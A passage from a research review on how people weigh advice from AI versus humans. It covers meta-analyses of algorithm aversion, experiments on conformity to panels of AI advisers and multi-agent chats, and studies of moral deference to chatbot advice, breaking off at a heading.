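| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
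| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The need for personal treatment made a large difference when AI seemed capable, but it did not make the difference the framework predicts when AI seemed less capable. People who already think a machine is worse at a task may need no further reason to avoid it. The ranges are also wide, so even in the first row roughly one result in five should show a preference for humans.

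The capability part of the framework is close to common sense, since people can be expected to prefer whichever adviser seems better. The personalization part is more informative because it explains why people turn down a machine they consider capable. But the analysis is not an independent test of the idea, because the pooled studies include those of Castelo, Longoni and their colleagues, which had already suggested it.

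The evidence counts against the alternative explanation that people simply avoid using machines for emotional matters. Coders' ratings of how emotional each task was did not help to predict appreciation. Among tasks where AI seemed capable, average appreciation was 0.18 for the more emotional ones and 0.07 for the less emotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero.

Qin, Lu and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour.

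### Four hard cases

Medical diagnosis is one of the framework's examples. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* notes that AI can diagnose skin cancer at least as well as people, but patients are reluctant to rely on it because they want personal treatment. Jackson Lu, who co-developed the framework, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want a doctor "who can see them as distinct from other people".

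However, a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh that wish. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer system should decide on a risky operation for a child who had been hit by a car and would probably be paralysed without it. When both had a 75 percent success rate, 7 percent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent chose the computer. The child's need for personal treatment was the same in both versions, so people seem to weigh it against accuracy. This fits Longoni and colleagues' account better than a rule that both conditions must hold.

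Recommending a joke requires some idea of what a particular person finds funny, so the framework predicts that people will prefer a human recommender. Writing a joke does not obviously require personal treatment, but many people doubt that machines have a sense of humour. When people guessed who had written a set of jokes, they credited humans with the funniest ones and AI with the least funny. But telling people that an AI or a human had written the same jokes made no difference to their ratings, so low expectations of AI's humour need not make a joke seem less funny.

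The closest evidence on sentencing decisions is an experiment on parole. Bigman and Gray asked 240 people how acceptable it was for a supercomputer or a state committee to decide whether to release prisoners. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.80 for the computer and 3.42 for the committee, a very large difference (d = 1.61). But the setup favoured the humans, because the description of parole mentioned the prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, and the committee included legal and mental health experts.

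The framework leaves open whose view of personal treatment should count. A defendant may want the judge to consider an unhappy childhood, while a voter may want identical sentences for identical crimes and see an impersonal judge as an advantage. MIT Sloan describes a similar conflict in hiring, where ranking CVs may seem impersonal to a recruiter but very personal to an applicant.

Moral questions differ because people cannot compare advisers' success rates on them. Someone may believe that an AI knows every argument about euthanasia without believing that it judges the issue better than a thoughtful friend. They may also dislike the way they expect it to reason. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies of AI moral advisers by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants. Participants expected such advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning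 more inclined to judge actions by their overall consequences, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. On moral questions, how capable an adviser seems may therefore depend partly on its values. Whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice once they have read it is a separate question.

### Rating advice and having to act on it

People who only judge advice have less at stake than people who must decide whether to follow it. In a meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, decision-makers, who had to accept or reject a recommendation, generally preferred a human's, while bystanders, who only evaluated what an AI or a human had produced, showed no significant preference. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's if they did not have to follow it, but were more likely to adopt one that a human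 had recommended.

Antoniou's results fit this pattern, since the participants were bystanders in this sense. The distinction may also explain why people's opinions about AI advice don't reliably predict their use of it.

Decision-makers' preference for humans was weaker when the matter felt psychologically distant, for instance because it had little to do with them. This is consistent with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people did not resist medical AI when choosing for someone else.

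Distance can explain only part of Logg and colleagues' results, though. Their participants had to use the advice, yet they relied more on the algorithm. Estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph is a distant matter, but distance should weaken the preference for humans, not reverse it. People probably also thought an algorithm would be good with numbers, which would fit the capability-personalization framework.

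### Taking a machine's advice and letting it decide

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants considered a machine that made the decision itself, rather than one that gave advice a person could reject. In the surgery story, they found it less acceptable for the computer to decide than for the doctor, both when the child died (1.91 versus 2.81 out of 5) and when the child recovered fully (2.71 versus 3.43). Expecting the machine to make a worse choice was therefore not their only reason for objecting.

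Bigman and Gray think that people object to letting machines decide partly because they believe machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants rated machines much lower than humans on both abilities, and these ratings statistically accounted for some or all of the difference in how acceptable they found machine and human decisions. But when a computer spoke expressively and described its emotions, people credited it with more feeling without becoming significantly more willing to let it decide. The researchers suspect that some people found an emotional machine eerie, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

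People were more willing to let the machine advise a doctor than to let it decide alone. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three ways of making the surgery decision, 64 chose to have the doctor decide with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer alone.

A doctor treating a child can judge how well a machine's recommendation suits the case and give it any weight from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it completely). Letting the machine decide sets the weight at 1 before anyone has seen the recommendation. The doctor can also correct an obvious mistake, explain the choice to the child's parents and take responsibility for it. These are reasons to keep a human in charge even if the machine is usually more accurate, so people who dislike machine decisions may still use machine advice.

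The question about acceptability also differs from the measures in most advice experiments because it concerns what a machine should be allowed to do, not how far a person would rely on it. Someone who would forbid a computer to make parole decisions might still follow its recommendations most of the time as a member of a parole board.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) compared advice with delegation on the same tasks. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. They then considered six new tasks, including handling a conflict with someone close, giving to charity and screening job candidates. Participants declined to consult any of the advisers in 12 percent of cases and declined to let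 any of them act on their behalf in 38 percent.

This difference has little to do with protecting other people. Participants refused to let an AI act on personal matters (37 percent) about as often as on tasks that affected others, such as hiring (40 percent). But all the choices were hypothetical, and participants had no human adviser to choose instead, so the experiment measures willingness to use AI rather than a preference between AI and humans.

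People with clear priorities were also more reluctant to ask an AI at all. The researchers measured how strongly each participant favoured one of two competing values, such as achievement over kindness to friends. The third of participants with the strongest priorities declined to consult any adviser in 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the third with the weakest. This exploratory result suggests that people may be less interested in AI advice on value questions when they already know what matters most to them.

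### Whether the reviews agree

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people. They found a small overall preference for humans (d = −0.15), which would be 3 points on the earlier 100-point scale. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average of −0.21 in a separate meta-analysis of 440 results on consumers' responses to AI.

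Qin, Lu and colleagues' figures look different because they divided the tasks into groups. Weighting the four averages in the table by the number of results behind each gives an overall average of about −0.2. All three reviews therefore show a mild preference for humans in the typical study. However, the reviews probably include many of the same studies, and the average depends on which tasks researchers chose to investigate, since more experiments on sales forecasts would raise it and more on parole would lower it.

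Li and colleagues' results on task differences mostly support the other research. After adjusting for other features of the studies, they found that acceptance was 0.48 higher when AI seemed more capable than humans. It was 0.20 lower for moral tasks, and 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions than when it only gave advice.

The reviews are harder to compare on behaviour. Li and colleagues' simple averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) did not differ reliably, but after the same adjustments, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. This resembles Qin, Lu and colleagues' finding that appreciation is weaker in behaviour, and the American Marketing Association's contrast between bystanders and decision-makers. But the categories do not match. Logg's revised estimates and Dietvorst's bets both count as behaviour, so we cannot use an average over the two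 to predict how much weight people will give to advice.

The reviews also differ on some details. Qin, Lu and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Li and colleagues found less acceptance of AI that looked or talked like a human. Both findings could be true, since a robot need not be humanlike. The reviews conflict more clearly on the effect of study design. Qin, Lu and colleagues found stronger appreciation when each participant saw only one source, but Li and colleagues found that this made no difference to acceptance.

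Acceptance seems to be rising. In Li and colleagues' adjusted analysis, it increased by 0.02 for each later year of publication (p = .027). At that rate, an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years. The trend comes from different experiments in different years, so changes in what researchers studied could account for part of it. Zehnle and colleagues likewise describe resistance to AI as rapidly evolving and often a product of how researchers study it.

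Much of this evidence is also older than the chatbots people now consult. The studies in Qin, Lu and colleagues' analysis date from 2000 to 2022, and only 37 of Li and colleagues' 287 results concerned general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. After adjustment, acceptance of these systems was 0.28 higher than of specialised ones. Experience with capable chatbots may well reduce people's reluctance further, but the framework implies this would happen mainly for impersonal tasks, unless people also come to feel that a chatbot understands their own situation.

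## Several AI advisers at once: number, agreement and dissent

Most experiments on machine advice give people one adviser at a time. Outside the laboratory, people can ask several chatbots the same question or meet many automated accounts in one discussion. Asch found that three opponents swayed people far more than one, that further opponents made little difference, and that a single dissenter greatly reduced the majority's influence. If AI advisers influence people in the same way, people's conclusions will depend on how many advisers they consult and whether those advisers agree, as well as on how good the advice is.

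### Panels of one, three and five

Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo tested this on questions with checkable answers. *More Isn't Always Better* describes their two experiments with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year around 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read the panel's advice and answered again.

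The advisers were decision trees, simple statistical models that sort cases using a series of questions. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 cases and kept those that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, so every adviser was 70 percent accurate, though they did not all make the same mistakes. The language model GPT-4o turned each tree's reasons into a short explanation. Participants' first answers were correct 64 percent of the time.

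In the first experiment, 260 people received advice from one, three or five trees. On the income task, people with three advisers ended up 73.7 percent correct, compared with 70.6 percent for people with one. On the dating task, the medians were about 68 percent with three advisers and 64 percent with one. Panel size made no reliable difference to predictions of reoffending, and people with five advisers were not reliably more accurate than people with one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment doesn't establish that five advisers are worse than three.

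It is still a little surprising that five did not help. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority of a panel of three would be right 78 percent of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

For a panel of five, the figure would be 84 percent. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that simple vote-counting would have made people steadily more accurate as panels grew, so social conformity must have played a part. But that follows only if additional advisers bring new information. Trees trained on the same 500 cases probably share many errors, so two more would probably add much less than the calculation suggests.

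Larger panels did not make people much more willing to follow advice. On the income task, when the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched to it 54 percent of the time with one adviser, 64 percent with three and 60 percent with five, but these differences were not statistically significant. Asch's confederates were unanimous when he compared groups of different sizes, whereas a panel of five advisers is more likely to be divided than a panel of three. To compare these results with his, we need to look at how the advisers voted.

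### What one dissenter costs a majority

On the income task, participants gave way 84 percent of the time when all three advisers contradicted them and 44 percent of the time when only two did. Unanimity helped people correct their mistakes, since they adopted the panel's answer in 90 percent of the cases where it was right, compared with 46 percent when the panel was split. But it also made them abandon correct answers, of which they kept only 21 percent against a unanimous panel and 60 percent against a split one. The additional switching therefore improved their accuracy only slightly, to 57 percent of the cases where a unanimous panel had contradicted them, compared with 51 percent where a split panel had.

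The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own. The margin is the number of advisers in the majority minus the number of dissenters.

| Panel | Margin | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two against one | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three against two | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three, unanimous | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
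| Four against one | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, unanimous | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

When the AI advisers all agreed, increasing their number had roughly the same effect as increasing the size of the majority in Asch's groups. People switched their answers much more often with three advisers than with one, but only a little more often with five than with three.

The margin matters because, when advisers are independent and equally accurate, each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, a vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a vote against it divides the odds by the same amount. A vote of three to none is therefore as strong as evidence as four to one, and a single adviser's opinion is as strong as a three-to-two split.

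A dissenting adviser seems to weaken a majority by more than one vote. When the majority's lead was the same, participants followed unanimous panels more often than divided ones on all three tasks. On the reoffending task, for example, participants changed 56 percent of their contrary answers when three advisers were unanimous and 38 percent when the advisers split four to one. These comparisons are between different groups of people, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test them, but they all point in the same direction.

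That resembles Asch's finding that a dissenter helps participants resist the majority even when the dissenter's answer is also wrong, but there may be reasons other than social pressure. Each adviser gave an explanation, so a dissenter supplied an argument for the participant's own answer. Participants may also have taken disagreement as a sign that a case was hard and that they could not trust any of the advisers on it. The researchers also did not control when the panel agreed. Agreement depended on the case, so cases with unanimous advice may have differed from the others in ways that also affected switching.

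Participants' reports suggest that most of the influence was informational. On a scale from 0 to 6, every group rated pressure from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, and ratings were no higher with five advisers than with one. One person described changing an answer after "thinking in terms of majority voting". A few mentioned pressure, including one who wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring".

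In the second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers photographs of human faces, names and a conversational tone. These changes had no reliable effect on accuracy or switching, although they should have strengthened the panel's influence if people yield to a panel because it feels like a social group. On the income task, for instance, people switched 63 percent of the time with the humanlike panel and 64 percent with the plain one.

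### The same arguments from more voices

A larger number of AI agents is a less obvious reason to change an opinion than a prediction, because people cannot check an opinion against an outcome. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger numbers change people's opinions anyway. It analysed online chats in which 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that they knew were AI. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

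The experiment's best feature is that the arguments were the same in every condition. In one condition a single agent presented all the points, and in another five agents took turns presenting them. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the number of agents.

Participants rated their agreement with five statements on each topic before and after the chats, on a scale from 1 to 6. Those opposed by three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those opposed by one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it. The 0.67-point gap, about 0.7 standard deviations, is fairly large for a short chat. But each group had about 30 people, and when the researchers analysed the two topics separately, the number of agents mattered on only one of them.

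Among participants who disagreed with the agents, five agents did not shift opinions reliably more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt so coercive that some participants pushed back, which psychologists call reactance. They did not measure reactance, though, and the only significant difference they report in this analysis is between one agent and three. With so few participants in each group, five agents could easily have had the same effect as three.

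Participants also reported more pressure from groups of agents than from a single agent. Their ratings of how far they felt they had to agree with opposing agents averaged 2.9 out of 7 with one agent and about 3.8 with three or five. In written answers, one person who faced a single agent mentioned pressure, compared with four who faced three agents and six who faced five. One compared the agents to a "high school clique".

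This is better evidence of normative influence than most robot experiments provide, but the pressure may not have come from the number of agents alone. The agents praised one another's points, and the chat's AI host remarked that they agreed with each other. Two participants said such remarks made them feel left out. A lone agent had no other agents to agree with, so the conditions differed in how much agreement was on display as well as in the number of agents.

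Song and colleagues also conclude that groups of agents lack the informational influence of human groups, because ratings of informational influence did not rise with the number of agents. They suggest that people see several agents as one source repeating itself. That would be reasonable, but the measure of informational influence is weak. One item asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who had yielded to pressure could also answer yes.

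A small pilot by some of the same researchers suggests that agents' apparent identity affects how much they influence people. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had 29 people discuss a children's charity with five agents that encouraged giving. Participants could donate up to $5 of their own pay. The average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the agents resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. It rose from $0.16 to $0.38 when they did not. This fits the old idea that people conform more to those who resemble them. However, because everyone met five agents and heard arguments for giving, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the group.

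### A majority, a lone dissenter and a growing minority

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) kept the number of agents at three and varied which side they took. Their 127 British and American participants joined a group chat with agents based on GPT-4o. For 41 participants, all three agents opposed their starting view throughout. For 43, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the remaining 43, one agent opposed it at first and the other two changed sides in the third and fourth rounds, turning the opposing minority into a majority.

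Each person discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as "Customers must always leave a tip at restaurants". They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 at the start and after each of the four rounds.

On factual tasks, the unanimous majority produced the largest shifts. By the last round, these exceeded the shifts in the other two arrangements by 0.75 and 1.04 standard deviations. On value tasks, the three arrangements hardly differed.

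But these shifts are absolute distances, so someone who moves 20 points towards the agents counts the same as someone who moves 20 points away from them. Lee and Lee also analysed direction and found no reliable difference between the three arrangements on either kind of task. Among people who faced a unanimous majority on a factual question, 24 percent were closer to the agents' side after every round than they had been at the start, 17 percent were further from it after every round, and the rest did not move consistently in one direction.

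The average movement in each case can be calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model. On factual questions, participants moved about 12 points towards the opposing view when all three agents held it, 13 points when only one did, and 3 points when the dissent spread. On value questions, they moved 4 points towards the opposing view when all three agents held it. In the other two arrangements, where most or all of the chat included some support for their view, they moved 2 and 5 points further towards their original side.

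On the factual questions, one agent moved participants as much on average as three did, which does not look like the effect of a majority. A better explanation may be that the agents had to oppose the participant whether or not the participant was right. Some agents therefore argued for a true answer and others for a false one, so people who knew or worked out the answer would have moved in different directions. With three opposing agents, 46 percent of participants changed sides at least once, compared with 26 percent with one. This fits a modest effect of unanimity, but the difference could also be due to chance.

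Lee and Lee suggest that the lone dissenter sometimes caused deeper reconsideration, in line with Moscovici's theory that consistent minorities produce conversion. The evidence is thin. On factual tasks, 14 of the 43 people with a lone dissenter had moved towards it in every round, compared with 10 of the 41 who faced a majority. Participants' ratings of how far they had really changed their minds were about the same in all three arrangements. Lee and Lee did not ask them again later, although conversion should last longer than compliance.

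Participants rated the agents as more trustworthy and competent when only one of them dissented. Lee and Lee attribute this to the dissenting agent, but the ratings are averages that include the two agents who supported the participant. People may have thought better of a group that mostly agreed with them.

### Why the two opinion experiments seem to disagree

Song and colleagues found that a group of agents could move opinions, while Lee and Lee found little difference between groups on value tasks. These results are easier to reconcile because the experiments made different comparisons. Song and colleagues compared three opponents with one, and Lee and Lee compared three opponents with three agents, some of which sided with the participant. Neither experiment tested the effect of three opponents compared with none.

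The topics also differed. Whether to allow self-driving cars depends partly on facts, such as how often they crash, and whether violent games make young people violent is largely an empirical question. A good argument can change someone's mind on these questions without changing their values. Lee and Lee chose value statements on which participants were unlikely to hold extreme views, but preferences about tipping or online meetings may still be harder to change by argument. Since each person discussed only one statement, differences between topics would also have added noise.

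The conflict between the two studies looks larger than it is because of the measures used. Lee and Lee found almost no difference on value tasks when measuring absolute distances, but their average directional movements differ by about 7 to 9 points on a 100-point scale between the unanimous majority and the other arrangements. Song and colleagues' gap of 0.67 points is 13 percent of their scale. Both gaps are in the direction Asch's work would predict, but both are uncertain, with about 30 people per group in one experiment and 42 in the other. Both data sets are compatible with unanimous AI opposition having a small or moderate effect on opinions.

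Both experiments lack a group that answered twice without talking to any agents. People who choose an extreme position in a hurry often choose a milder one the second time, and when the agents hold the opposite view, that shift looks like persuasion. Adding a group that read the same arguments as plain text would also separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the agents.

### Openly labelled bots

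An experiment at Heidelberg University used bots that gave no arguments. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports on 72 people, mostly students, who took part in a "quiz show" in the summer of 2022. They first answered 23 general knowledge questions and gave their opinion on six statements about economic policy. They then saw three bots' answers and answered everything again. The instructions said that these were bots and that they made decisions about as well as average people. Each bot appeared on screen with a nickname and an AI-generated photograph of a face.

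The bots were simple scripts. On 20 of the factual questions, all three gave the same answer. On the policy statements, the program calculated the bots' answer from the participant's first reply. In half of the design, the bots moved towards the opposite side of the issue, and in the other half they took a more extreme version of the participant's side.

The conformity rate was 63.4 percent on factual questions and 22.9 percent on policy statements. The factual rate is the share of possible switches to the bots' answers that participants made, minus the share of possible switches away from them. For example, someone who switched to the bots' answer on seven of ten questions where they had first disagreed, and away from it on one of ten where they had agreed, would score 70 − 10 = 60 percent. The policy rate is how far the participant moved towards the bots' position, as a share of the distance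 between that position and the participant's first one. This is the same calculation as the weight of advice, so the bots' unanimous opinion had a weight of about 0.23. Neither rate is the percentage of participants who conformed.

The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that people conformed almost three times as much on facts. Both were clearly above zero. The high factual rate makes sense because participants earned money mainly for correct answers in the second round, had only ten seconds for each, and could reasonably think that three average quiz players who agreed were probably right. Participants who had known fewer answers in the first round conformed more.

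The policy result is more interesting because the bots' answers were no evidence about which policy is better. *Social Conformity to Bots* attributes the movement mainly to normative pressure, but also considers an informational explanation, that people unsure of their views may have taken the bots' agreement as a sign of some expertise. People who did worse on the quiz also moved further on policy, which fits the informational explanation at least as well.

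Nobody answered the questions twice without bots, so some of the movement may have been ordinary inconsistency. If people were just drifting back towards moderate answers, they would seem to approach bots on the opposite side but move away from bots more extreme than themselves. The effect did not differ significantly between these two conditions, so drift is less likely to explain all of it, though 72 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

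It is also unclear how many participants remembered that the others were bots. When the experimenter later asked them to describe the others in their group, 90 percent did not mention that they were bots, and some described personalities or political views. They may have forgotten, or thought it too obvious to mention. If they had forgotten, the experiment shows less about conformity to machines than about how little effect a bot label has once an account has a name and a face.

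### Groups that mix people and AI agents

In all these experiments, one person faced a group made up only of machines. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 that mixed people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, every member described the same ambiguous shape in one sentence, then saw a randomly chosen partner's description. The more alike the two sentences were, the more money the players earned. Players knew that a partner could be a person or an AI, but not which.

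The researchers varied the number of agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end. Similarity was 0.70 with no agents, 0.75 with three, 0.53 with eight, 0.59 with twelve and 0.73 with eighteen. Chen and colleagues interpret this as three stages: a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, a larger number make agreement harder, and a large majority leads the people to adopt its way of speaking.

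The content changed as well. The group settled on descriptions of a sitting rabbit when people led and on lists of triangles and squares when agents led. People in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three, even though they had helped produce it.

That is an unusual form of compliance. Players earned money by matching each other, so they had a reason to adopt the most common description even if they thought it poor and did not care what anyone thought of them, much as drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road. The result is therefore more informative about shared language and habits, where people mainly need to do as others do, than about judgments that people want to get right.

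The three stages are also less certain than the statistics make them seem. Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers tested each proportion of agents on a single group, and the group with eighteen agents contained only six people. Some groups may agree more easily than others. When the researchers put eight weaker agents in a group instead, similarity was 0.73, so the effect of a given number of agents evidently depends on the model too.

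Even so, two of the observations help to explain how agents can dominate a group without arguing. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's, and the agents changed less in the early rounds. In a further test, Chen and colleagues instructed eight agents to keep to their own wording. The group then agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. This may resemble the influence of a consistent minority that Moscovici described, though the reason here may simply be that people who are paid to match others move towards whoever refuses to change.

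### When agreement among agents is evidence

Whether it is reasonable to follow several AI agents that agree depends on why they agree. Three people's accounts of an accident are better evidence than one if each person saw it from a different window, but not if all three heard about it from the same neighbour. AI agents may also lack independence, either because they share a model or much of their training data and so make the same mistakes, or because they see each other's answers and copy them.

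There is evidence that AI models copy the answers of others. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave several open models that can process images easy visual tasks, including a version of Asch's lines. The models chose correctly between two options when they answered alone. The researchers then showed them a list of wrong answers, supposedly from other participants. The probability of a wrong answer rose with the length of the list, and for some models it came close to 100 percent with ten answers. In one model they examined closely, the effect almost vanished when half of the listed answers were right, and it weakened considerably when only a fifth were right.

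Bellina and colleagues take the effect of broken unanimity as a sign that the models respond to social disagreement. A simpler possibility is that the models were continuing a pattern in their input, as language models tend to do. A list that repeats one letter makes that letter more likely to come next, and a mixed list would weaken this tendency. Pattern continuation less easily explains why the models conformed more when the same letters were attributed to scientists or judges than when they were attributed to children or chatbots.

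The models were much less capable than today's best. The larger ones conformed less on simple tasks but were still vulnerable to conformity on tasks near the limit of their ability, where a person would most want a second opinion. Whatever the mechanism, an agent that answers after seeing others' answers may not add an independent opinion.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a question has two equally likely answers, and that each of three agents is right 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

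0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If they are copies of one another, it is just 0.70, the same as for one agent. Now suppose that there is an even chance that all three are repeating a single judgment and an even chance that they are independent. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.76

With five agreeing agents instead of three, the result is 0.74. Agreement among five is slightly weaker evidence because five independent agents would rarely all agree, so when they do, they are more likely to be repeating one judgment.

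In the opinion experiments, both Lee and Lee and Song and colleagues decided in advance which side each agent would take. Participants could therefore learn something from the agents' arguments, but nothing from how many agents agreed. One of Lee and Lee's participants suspected this, writing that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted".

In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, by contrast, whether the trees agreed did depend on the case. It is unclear how much the trees' errors overlapped, and so how much weight a unanimous panel deserved. If they overlapped as much as in the example, the majority's answer would have a 76 percent chance of being right when all three advisers agreed and a 70 percent chance when one dissented. That is a difference of only six percentage points, yet people on the income task were almost twice as likely to give way to the unanimous panel.

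## Moral advice from chatbots: deference or response to reasons

Tsuchiya and Baba's AI advisers explained every prediction, so a participant who switched answers may have followed either the votes or the explanations. Many philosophers think this difference matters a great deal on moral questions, though it hardly matters when predicting someone's income, since a correct answer is useful however a person reaches it. Psychologists have recently begun to test whether people who get moral advice from a chatbot follow its verdict or its reasons.

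### Two ways to take advice

Suppose a woman has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, then learns that she could get $300 for it online. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells her to keep her promise. If she keeps her promise because the chatbot said so, she is deferring, which means adopting a view because of who or what asserted it rather than because of the reasons given.

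The chatbot might also point out that her uncle has probably stopped looking for another laptop. If she had not thought of this and sees for herself that backing out would be unfair to him, she is responding to a reason, which would be just as good if it came from somebody she distrusts.

Nobody gave reasons in Asch's experiments, so any informational influence there worked through deference. A chatbot usually gives a recommendation and reasons together, and both can sway the same person. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use "deference" for any case where the fact that something was recommended carries considerable weight, even if the reasons carry some too. Some philosophers use the word only when the recommendation overrides everything else.

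The distinction suggests two tests, one that varies the chatbot's track record and one that removes its reasons. If the woman is deferring, the track record should affect whether she follows the advice, and she should follow a bare recommendation about as readily as one with good reasons. If she is responding to reasons, the track record should matter little, but she should be much less likely to follow a recommendation given without reasons.

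### Objections to moral deference

Believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or an ethics professor says so seems odder than deferring to physicists about the states of matter. Landes and colleagues summarise philosophers' objections to such moral deference. Hills and Howell argue that it limits moral growth. A woman who keeps her promise because a chatbot told her to has not learned what is wrong with breaking it, and may be no wiser the next time. Others object that deferring is not what a virtuous person does, that it is inauthentic, or that people who defer contribute less to their community's moral thinking. A further worry about chatbots is that language models produce likely text, with no commitment to the truth of their advice.

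The best reply is that refusing to defer can harm the people the decision affects. The uncle wants fair treatment, whether or not his niece understands why it is fair. If an adviser is more reliable than she is, her refusal to defer protects her moral growth but makes him more likely to be treated unfairly. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, also argue that an AI adviser could respect and even enhance people's autonomy if it took their own principles and values into account.

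However, the argument from reliability works only if the adviser is better at morality and people can recognise that it is. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which is disputed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program that could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of one ethicist. The argument is therefore strongest where informed people mostly agree, as they do about keeping ordinary promises.

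### Ratings with and without the AI label

People think well of AI moral advice when they don't know where it comes from. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and rated the model's as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but not significantly different in nuance. *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference among 404 people.

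Ratings like these measure how advice reads, and fluent prose may explain some of them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an experiment that Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. In that experiment, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university students.

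In the first of four studies in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find a group hiding in a cellar. Participants gave their own answer and then read advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, with the same substance in both cases. They trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

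Participants distrusted the AI even when it agreed with them, and seemed to regard the agreement as a fluke. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that person in future, but this did not hold for the AI. People's dislike of machines making moral decisions evidently extends to machines that only give advice.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist. One group saw no advice and was asked whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4 percent of cases. A second group read advice from both the columnist Appiah and GPT-4, correctly labelled, and picked GPT-4's as more useful in 46.8 percent of cases. A third group read the advice without labels and picked GPT-4's in 53.7 percent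 of cases.

The rise from 27 to 47 percent is hard to interpret, because the first group chose an adviser and the second compared two pieces of writing. The second and third groups can be compared directly, and the difference suggests that the label reduced preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points, a modest drop for advice that people can read and judge for themselves. None of these studies measured whether the advice changed anybody's mind.

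### Advice on sacrificing one life for five

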